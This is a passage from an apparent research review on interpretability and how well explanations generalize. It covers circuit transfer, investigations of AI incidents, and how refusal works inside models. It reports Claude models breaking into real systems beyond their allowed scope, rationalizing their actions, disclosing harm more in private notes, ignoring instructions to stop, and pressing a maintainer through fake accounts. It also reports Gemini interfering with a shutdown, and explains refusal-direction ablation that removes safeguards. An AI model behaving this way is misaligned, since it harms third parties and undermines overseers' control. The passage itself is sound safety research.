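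The widest test of transfer is Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model has to track which object is in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

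Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can score well on the studied inputs while combining parts of two mechanisms, which the score does not reveal. When they mixed arithmetic problems with the box task, the search returned a single circuit of this kind. It did well on both tasks, even though the circuit for each task alone did badly on the other.

Circuits that look different can still implement the same mechanism, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using tokens that ranged from rare to common in the models' training data. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search had apparently picked different subsets of interchangeable connections. This objection applies less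 to Rai and colleagues' result because they ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts. But they estimated noise by resampling test prompts, which doesn't account for chance in the search for circuits, so some of the failures could still reflect that.

### Evidence from larger models

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The median model solved 87.4% of problems written in digits, such as "44 + 22", but 36.4% of the same problems in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, the researchers found the 1% of neurons that mattered most for problems in digits, then measured how much the model used these neurons on the other formats.

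Models with more overlap between their circuits for digits and for English words were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result could be due to chance. On individual problems, a model that barely used the digit neurons was almost always wrong, while one that used them was more likely to be right but still often failed. So the method predicts failure better than success, which may suit a safety team that mainly wants to know when not to trust a model.

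In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as neuron use did in English, and better in Spanish. Uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for neuron use. Uncertainty is also easier to measure, since anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate it. Neuron use still added some information beyond uncertainty.

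*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) is closer to a true forecast, because the researchers wrote down their predictions before collecting the data. Barez and colleagues point to recent calls for falsifiable interpretability claims, and recording predictions in advance is a simple way to make them. The circuit, which handles prompts where a model learns to label items from a few examples, was found using superficial patterns and arbitrary labels. It was then tested on natural categories such as animals and food. It carried over in three model families when the labels were still arbitrary. When the labels were meaningful words, only about half of the models' preference for the right label came from the examples in the prompt, the rest came from what the words already meant, and further components became involved.

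Similar work on image classifiers has had more success in ranking models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, scored 48 classifiers by whether each class keeps its own circuit across styles of picture:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

The ranking of models by this score correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on activations. The paper also proves that the score recovers the true ranking as the number of sampled styles grows. However, the proof assumes that models with better accuracy on unfamiliar styles have higher scores, which the paper tests in experiments but does not derive.

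### A correct explanation and a useful predictor

An explanation is causally correct if changing the parts of the model it names has the effect on behavior that it describes. It is predictive if people can use it to work out what the model will do on inputs they have not tried. Violation-detecting heads meet both criteria. Sign-matching heads predict nesting but work against it, and the early-layer representations in Huang and colleagues' study strongly affect answers but do not predict which ones are right.

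Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. An anesthetist might use hair color to anticipate a problem with a dose, but dyeing the patient's hair would not change how the patient responds to the drug. Similarly, a correlate may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several models to worry about, but a developer who wants to remove a behavior needs to know what causes it.

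Correlates have two drawbacks. First, somebody has to establish the correlation. Li and colleagues could do this because they had many models and could check how they behaved on the test strings. Second, a correlate can disappear while the behavior remains. In models with sign-matching heads, flattening attention removed the correlate of nesting, but the models nested more. Further training could likewise remove a warning sign inside a larger model while leaving the behavior in place.

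A causal explanation is less vulnerable to this, but only where the cause still operates. Researchers can't assume it does, because ablation effects on familiar strings correlate only weakly with those on unfamiliar strings. They have to repeat the intervention on the new inputs, which they can't do without examples of those inputs.

### What toy tasks can show about frontier models

The parenthesis models have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters and do one artificial task, but they are counterexamples to the claims that near-perfect behavior on familiar inputs reveals what a model will do elsewhere and that a component with no effect on those inputs can be ignored. Li and colleagues likewise describe the gap they found between prediction and causation as proof that such cases exist. Nothing about large models suggests that they avoid these problems.

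The toy results can't show how common these cases are in frontier models, or whether attention patterns would predict anything useful about them. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could generate unlimited strings on which the rules disagree. Nobody has a comparable list of the rules a frontier model might follow when it behaves well in a safety test. Individual heads may also matter less in a large model, and a developer has at most a handful of comparable models, instead of 270, from which to learn a correlation. The studies of larger language models fill only part of this gap, since they mostly concern short tasks with known answers and models with at most 32 billion parameters.

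The test's design is easier to transfer than its results. A developer could choose a shift that matters, such as from short chats to long tasks with tool access, and record what the internals predict before running the model on the new inputs. The developer should also predict the same behavior from the training settings and from the model's confidence, because in several of these studies one of these predicted behavior at least as well as the internals did.

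## Explaining an incident after it has happened

When an AI model does something harmful, its developer usually wants to know what caused the action in this run, what change would have altered that action, and whether the same cause will act elsewhere. An investigation can answer one of these questions without answering the others, because they require findings that generalize to different degrees.

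A claim about what caused the model's behavior in an incident is about that case only. For example, an investigator might claim that an agent deleted a customer's files because it misidentified them as test data.

A claim about what would have changed the model's action also concerns one run, but the evidence for it comes from many runs. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. Investigators therefore resample. They rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the information it sees, and count how often it takes the action.

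effect of an edit = share of reruns with the action after the edit − share without the edit

The result is a distribution-bound claim about continuations of one transcript. A developer can use it to judge whether a clearer instruction would probably have prevented the incident, but not to predict how the model behaves on other tasks.

Whether the cause will act elsewhere is a question of transfer, and the developer has to specify whether "elsewhere" means other tasks, a newer model, or ordinary use instead of a test. Knowing the root cause, meaning whatever in training gave the model the tendency, would help. But an explanation of one incident can be correct and still leave the root cause unknown. For example, saying that a model deleted files because it mistook them for test data doesn't explain why training produced a model that deletes files without checking.

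### Four incidents during security tests

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

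Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real machines installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database. An internal research model broke into other organizations' systems after its target shut down, and stopped when it recognized a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine after accidentally cutting off its target and failing to end the task. Anthropic found this incident later than the others and has studied it less closely.

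In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

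The July explanation failed because the investigators treated the model's account of its beliefs as sufficient evidence of what it believed. Lack of generality wasn't the cause, since the explanation covered only runs they already had.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

The September investigators started from the same chain of thought but compared it with other evidence. During the incident, Mythos 5 described 72% of the outputs it received as simulated, clearly labeled only three (about 1%) as signs of the real internet, and ignored the question for the rest. Anthropic then showed the same outputs, one at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. The model was therefore able to recognize the evidence, and something about its situation during the run changed how it described that evidence.

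The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. It labeled 31% of what it found there as evidence of a real system, while a separate instance that saw the same items without the context labeled 66% that way.

The investigators also paused the transcripts at many points and inserted questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions and was near zero when it published.

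Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. When it acknowledged possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

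Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company and in 75% that it was authorized to access the system. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

The answers a model gives when questioned halfway through a transcript are hard to rely on as accounts of why it acted. Anthropic found that the wording of a question influenced them, and each answer is new text that may not match whatever led to the model's earlier actions. The answers are better evidence of inconsistency, since two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief.

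### Editing the evidence

Resampling tests a stated reason without relying on the model's honesty. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

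If the attacks had depended on the model's belief that everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made them rarer. It didn't, which is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. This doesn't show that the belief was irrelevant, though. When the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

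Instructions also quickly became less effective. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came last in the transcript, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects that such momentum also contributed to the biased reading of new evidence.

For Opus 4.7, the results separate two explanations that its transcript leaves tangled together:

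| Edit to the transcript | Reruns that engaged the real target | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | |
| Record showing an established real business | 67% | −2 points |
| Notice from the system that access is not permitted | 23% | −46 points |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | −69 points |

The model had already said the company was real, so, as expected, more evidence of this made almost no difference, while evidence about permission made a large difference. After the system's notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data without trying to change anything or get past controls.

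Resampling also showed that the best-behaved moment in the three incidents was probably luck. The internal research model had stopped when it recognized a real company, but in reruns from that point it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, but if the same influences kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Someone who had read only the transcript could have concluded that this model stops when it sees a real company's name, which most of the reruns contradict.

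A different edit to the instructions worked much better. It gave the model a way to end the task if the environment had failed, and the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Edits and simulated responses can make a transcript less realistic. A rerun that starts late also includes any harmful behavior that came before it, so a model that continues an attack from action 67 might not have begun one from action 1.

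### What the activations added

Anthropic also examined the models' activations with two tools. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into text. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a collection of texts.

While Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real. The surrounding reasoning expressed no such doubt.

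In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the NLA's readings repeatedly described rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Mythos 5 was writing an argument that would let it continue, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

In the internal research model, the investigators found stable signs of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. They found no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference makes it less likely that the signs were random noise. It doesn't rule out the innocent reading that the signs come from writing a case for continuing, because a model that stops doesn't write one.

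Anthropic concludes that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, but is inconclusive on its own. Without examining the model's internals, the investigators would still have had the comparison with fresh instances, the shifting answers and the edited reruns, which are enough to establish biased reasoning and recklessness. Activations might have shown whether Mythos 5 misread the evidence or registered it correctly and wrote something else, but the internal evidence was too weak to settle this, and the other methods bear on it only indirectly.

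Anthropic most trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly at odds with the July mistake, which the comparisons did the most to correct. The comparisons are also the results least affected by errors in the language models that graded the text, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient tends to be so in both conditions.

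### From one run to other tasks and models

Anthropic tested whether the behavior was limited to these transcripts by building a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

Those rates are specific to the exercise, in which an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behavior. Nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear permissions. The results are also confounded because, in every run with severe harm, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was in fact a simulation. The evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than the newer models is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

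Results on other tasks were mixed. In non-security coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing its sandbox, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face, no production Claude model attacked. Anthropic had deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs.

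Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked, and the rate did not rise as training went on. The most common form, in 42% of the flagged episodes, was reasoning that a test would not check for a violation. Dismissing a situation as unreal, as Mythos 5 did in the incident, accounted for only 0.5%. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, which may explain part of the improvement in newer models. However, this reduction is weak evidence about what caused the biased reasoning.

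Anthropic's figures also suggest that biased reasoning can't fully explain why Mythos 5 stands out. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 in the stress tests. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 averaged at least 4.5, yet they took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs of the simulated exercise. Mythos 5 may be more reckless, or better able to carry out what it starts.

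### One incident, two investigations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident while running capture-the-flag exercises in July 2026, but it had switched on internet access deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious one, it tried and failed to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

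AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, made more cautious claims about the model's beliefs than Anthropic had in July. AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It also identified contributing factors outside the model, such as prompts that wrongly ruled out the intended solution, though the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

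AISI and Anthropic published separate alignment investigations on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) worked from a summary of the transcript, the kind that replaces earlier text when a long task outgrows the model's memory. They took the summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model resume in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

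With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 reruns. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. So for this transcript, AISI could say that the additions changed the model's answers, while the instruction not to attack changed its actions.

Timing may explain why this result appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line always stopped the original route. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary at the start of up to 50 further turns, with the attack already under way. Mythos 5's tendency to disregard older instructions would produce this pattern, but neither experiment was designed to test that explanation.

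Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments favored the conclusion that would let the model continue. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which is similar to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. AISI suspects that training favored conclusions that help to complete tasks, but describes its evidence for this as relatively indirect.

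AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises of a similar kind. Its results and those from Anthropic's September exercise agree that Mythos 5 was the worst, but on little else:

| Model | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action | AISI: attempted to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
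| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's measure is broader, since it includes behavior like faking an identity, and the scenarios also differed. Even so, a reader who took either column as Opus 5's rate of misbehavior would badly misjudge the other.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two October reports, which agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer ones behaved much better, but disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of samples, far less often than the newer Claude models did. More runs of the same exercise won't settle whether evaluation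 awareness explains the newer models' better behavior.

AISI drew its conclusions from transcripts, answers and reruns, and none from the models' internals. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team also worked on this incident. However, the points on which the two organizations agree are visible in the models' behavior. Activations could be more useful for the point in dispute, because a model may recognize a test without saying so in its output.

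### Apparent self-preservation in Gemini

A simpler case needed no interpretability tools. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, examined this behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

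The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the assigned problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. The prompt included instructions both to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, but didn't make clear which came first. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering with it.

The researchers took their hypothesis from the chain of thought and tested it by editing the prompt. If Gemini had a drive to stay running, it should still have resisted shutdown at least some of the time after the clarification. The result explains Gemini's behavior in that scenario, but doesn't show that it would never resist shutdown in another one. Opus 4.7 is a similar case, since an explicit prohibition stopped it completely. Mythos 5 is much less similar, because it kept attacking after AISI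 had told it that the maintainer was real, and sometimes after a direct instruction to stop.

### Using a tool on a strange transcript

Incidents worth investigating are usually unlike the model's ordinary behavior, which is a problem for any tool that reads its activations. The runs in Anthropic's assessment lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and in some of them the model argued at length about whether the internet was real. An NLA trained on more ordinary text might produce fluent nonsense on such a transcript.

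Investigators can check the tool's reading by other means. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs, they checked the readings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompt. In the Mythos 5 case, the NLA's output hinted that the network was real. This was consistent with two sources that don't depend on the NLA, the judgment of fresh instances and the model's greater candor in private notes. Agreement between the NLA and the template lens is weaker evidence, because both read the same activations and an odd transcript could produce errors in both.

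This works well for a reading that affects behavior, which investigators can test by resampling. It works less well for a passing doubt that the model didn't write down. The fresh instances show that Mythos 5 could recognize a real system, but not that it did so when it acted.

The checks also can't confirm a negative result. Using its tools, Anthropic found no sign that the internal research model had hidden any uncertainty in its reasoning, except at one point in the transcript. That is reassuring only if the tools reliably detect hidden uncertainty in transcripts like this one.

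A similar objection applies to black-box methods, because an edited transcript is also an unusual input and the model may detect this. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it detected the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### How much the investigations settled

The investigations were best at establishing what would have changed the action. An explicit prohibition would very probably have stopped Opus 4.7, a way to end the task would have stopped the internal research model, and a clear order of priorities stopped Gemini. For Mythos 5, whether an instruction worked depended on how recently the model had read it. Findings that hold only for continuations of one transcript were enough to support each of these conclusions.

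The cause is clear for Gemini and fairly clear for Opus 4.7, which assumed that a company it could reach, with nearly the right name, was part of the exercise. For Mythos 5, the investigators refuted the simple explanation but did not fully replace it. "Biased reasoning" describes how the model handled the evidence, but doesn't explain what produced the bias or whether the model at some level knew better. A more trustworthy reading of the activations in this one run would help answer those questions, while more general findings about Mythos 5 might not help much.

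It is still mostly unknown whether the same causes will affect behavior in other situations. The simulations show that the behavior also occurs outside the original transcripts and in more than one company's models, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, and there are two competing explanations for the improvement in newer models. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one to its pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.

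## Explaining why a model refuses

Refusal analysis studies what inside a model makes it decline a request. It has three uses, and they need findings of different generality.

A developer may want to explain one refusal, such as why a model wouldn't help an administrator test a firewall. The interpretability tool has to work on that prompt, but the explanation doesn't have to hold for others. The developer can often check the explanation by changing the prompt and running the model again.

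Developers also want to reduce wrongful refusals (refusals of harmless requests). *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that safety training makes models prone to these, especially in critical work such as securing systems and analyzing malware. Fixing this requires a distribution-bound claim about the harmless requests people send, and a claim that the model will still refuse harmful ones. Attackers choose some of the harmful requests, so a good average on a test set isn't enough to support the second claim.

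The most demanding use is predicting whether a model will still refuse new kinds of requests, such as those in another language or late in a long conversation. This requires a transfer claim, or a worst-case claim if the prediction must cover anything an attacker might try.

### One direction in thirteen models

Much of the current work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction in the activations that separated harmful instructions from harmless ones on average. Removing this direction made the models answer many harmful instructions that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially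 harmful".

In the yoga example, the model refused because the researchers had added a vector, but its reply gave the dangers of yoga as the reason. Asking a model why it refused can therefore produce a false explanation.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence comes from instructions in public collections, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones in the main tests. The result was strong on those prompts and held across five model families.

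### Harmful requests and refused requests

Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions in such collections and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both. The parenthesis models posed the same problem because both rules fit every training string.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also studies cases where a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. It compares activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that close the user's turn.

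| Request | Activations at the end of the request tend to resemble | Activations at the end of the prompt tend to resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

A model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness and tested it by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along that direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

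A reader of the researchers' forum post about this work objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it, so the refusal direction had arguably failed to cause a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by producing the words that models typically use to refuse. If so, the name "refusal direction" overstates what it does. The separation between harmfulness and refusal has held up, and *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for the two.

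Models may also differ in what their refusals depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 42 pairs of matched requests. It swapped increasingly large parts of the model's representation of moral content between the two requests in each pair. Larger swaps had more effect on the model's moral judgments, but swapping more than a single direction for harm had no further effect on refusal. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, a less thorough check suggested that refusal does draw on broad moral content, so an explanation of refusal in OLMo-3 may be wrong for Llama.

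### Why a direction that works may not explain refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that control refusal. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁·b₁ + λ₂·b₂ + … + λₙ·bₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors. All the models they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions, although the directions in larger cones worked less reliably.

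Perpendicular directions can still interact, because removing one early in the network may weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several. They can't rule out other regions that control refusal, and they optimized all their directions toward the same target responses, which may have hidden other mechanisms.

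If many directions can each switch refusal on or off, showing that one of them can doesn't establish that the model relied on it for a particular request.

Refusals of different kinds also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some prompts were harmful, while others were too incomplete to answer or asked for something the model couldn't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of these directions similarly made the models refuse more of everything. The refusals differed mainly in their wording, with a direction from incomplete requests producing short expressions of confusion and one from safety refusals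 producing talk of harm and illegality.

Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals in the safety categories, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. On a pooled set of prompts, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp reduction in the safety categories. Removing a direction drawn from all 11 sets reversed 70% to 87%. An SAE analysis may explain the difference. It found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer tail of features specific to a few. A direction made from one kind of refusal mixes shared and specific features, and researchers who study only that kind can't tell which of them will carry over to other kinds.

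Adding a direction also shows only what happens once the direction is strongly present. In ordinary use, the request itself has to activate the direction, and adding it artificially skips this step, which matters most on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary question about yoga doesn't activate the direction, and neither do some harmful requests.

### Explaining one refusal

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) comes close to explaining individual refusals. It compares original prompts that put forward a proposition with two variants, one that questions the proposition and one that questions and then reaffirms it. In 13 selected cases, the model refused only the original, even though the reaffirmed version endorsed the same proposition. Restoring the internal difference between the original and the reaffirmed version brought the refusal back in 12 of the 13.

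This is good evidence that the difference caused the change in each of those 12 cases. It is weaker evidence about what the difference represents, since restoring enough of one prompt's activations is likely to restore the model's behavior on that prompt.

Other findings can help identify the kind of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds partly separate directions for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. In a matched example, steering along the knowledge-specific direction led to replies framed around not knowing, and steering along the safety-specific one led to replies framed around safety. Zhao and colleagues' distinction also helps. The developer has a different problem if the model refused the firewall request because it represented the request as harmful than if it represented the request as harmless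 and refused anyway.

For reasoning models, an explanation has to include the chain of thought. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 harmful instructions that it always refused. Steering reversed 39% of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept fixed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning without steering reversed 48%. Naming a direction would therefore give only part of the cause. Yang and colleagues tested a single model and did not establish which steps in its reasoning mattered.

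Published findings already serve this use fairly well, since an explanation has to hold only for the prompt in question.

### Whether steering carries over to new prompts

Many proposed repairs for refusal rely on steering, which is less dependable than its average effect suggests. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering in two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. For several sets, steering moved the model in the wrong direction on almost half the inputs.

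Steering can have a positive average effect even if it backfires on many inputs. If it raises the score of the intended answer by 3 points on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 points on the other 40%, the average effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1 point. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that steering works.

Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labeled A, and others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data they used to make the vectors.

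They also tested transfer by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering tended to work well on the same sets before and after this change, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama 2 7B and 0.694 in Qwen 1.5 14B. It carried over better when the model's unsteered behavior was similar in both settings. This is a drawback because people often steer a model to get behavior it doesn't normally show.

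*Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites this correlation as one reason for testing steering's effects on safety with a sample of 250 prompts from a single dataset. But Tan and colleagues measured average effects on multiple-choice questions under a particular change of instructions, so their result gives little assurance about written answers to unfamiliar harmful requests.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers two ways to anticipate failure. A steering vector v is usually an average of differences d between pairs of activations, and steering works better when the individual differences point in a similar direction:

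agreement = average of cos(d, v) over the pairs

Steering also works better when the activations for the two opposing behaviors form clearly separate groups. Developers can compute both measures before steering, but only for the data they used to make the vector.

Steering a model for another purpose can also cause refusals. In *IDEEA* (2026), a standard method of steering Llama 2 7B toward truthful answers raised its truthfulness score, but refusals rose to 31% of answers. A method that chose among several steering directions for each input avoided this problem.

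### Reducing wrongful refusals

Joad and colleagues' results show that a crude repair can make a model much less safe. Their controlled test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. Removing the safety direction cut wrongful refusals from 50% to nearly zero, but it also sharply reduced refusals of harmful prompts in the safety categories. Adding the direction to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse all 200 prompts.

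More selective changes do better. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into edits to individual components of the model. In Llama 2 7B, it compared these edits with ordinary steering, using about 1,000 harmless prompts that safety-trained models often refuse:

| Version of the model | Average safety score | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Moderate steering | 60.5% | 65.8% |
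| Strongest steering | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Component edits | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The edits gave a safety score almost 28 points higher than steering did, at about the same rate of wrongful refusals. But the edited model wrongly refused more often than the original did, so the edits don't fix a model that already refuses too much.

The same caveat applies to *OPIUM* (2026), which adjusts a refusal vector to keep the steered model close to the unsteered one on harmless prompts. The adjustment is meant to limit the wrongful refusals that steering introduces. Steering with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimized directions also produced more refusals of harmful requests than steering with the averaged direction at any given rate of wrongful refusals, but this again compares two ways of steering.

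*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) addresses wrongful refusals. Safety training teaches models to associate certain cues in harmful requests with refusing, so they are more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble those cues. Adding harmless training examples with similar cues substantially reduced wrongful refusals across several model families while preserving strong defenses against jailbreaks. The internal analysis helped explain the problem, but the fix was a change to the training data.

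That result partly depends on counting refusals by keyword, which can miss most of them. In Yang and colleagues' reasoning model, matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught only 36% of the refusals that people had identified. A repair that only changed how a model words its refusals could look like a success under such a count.

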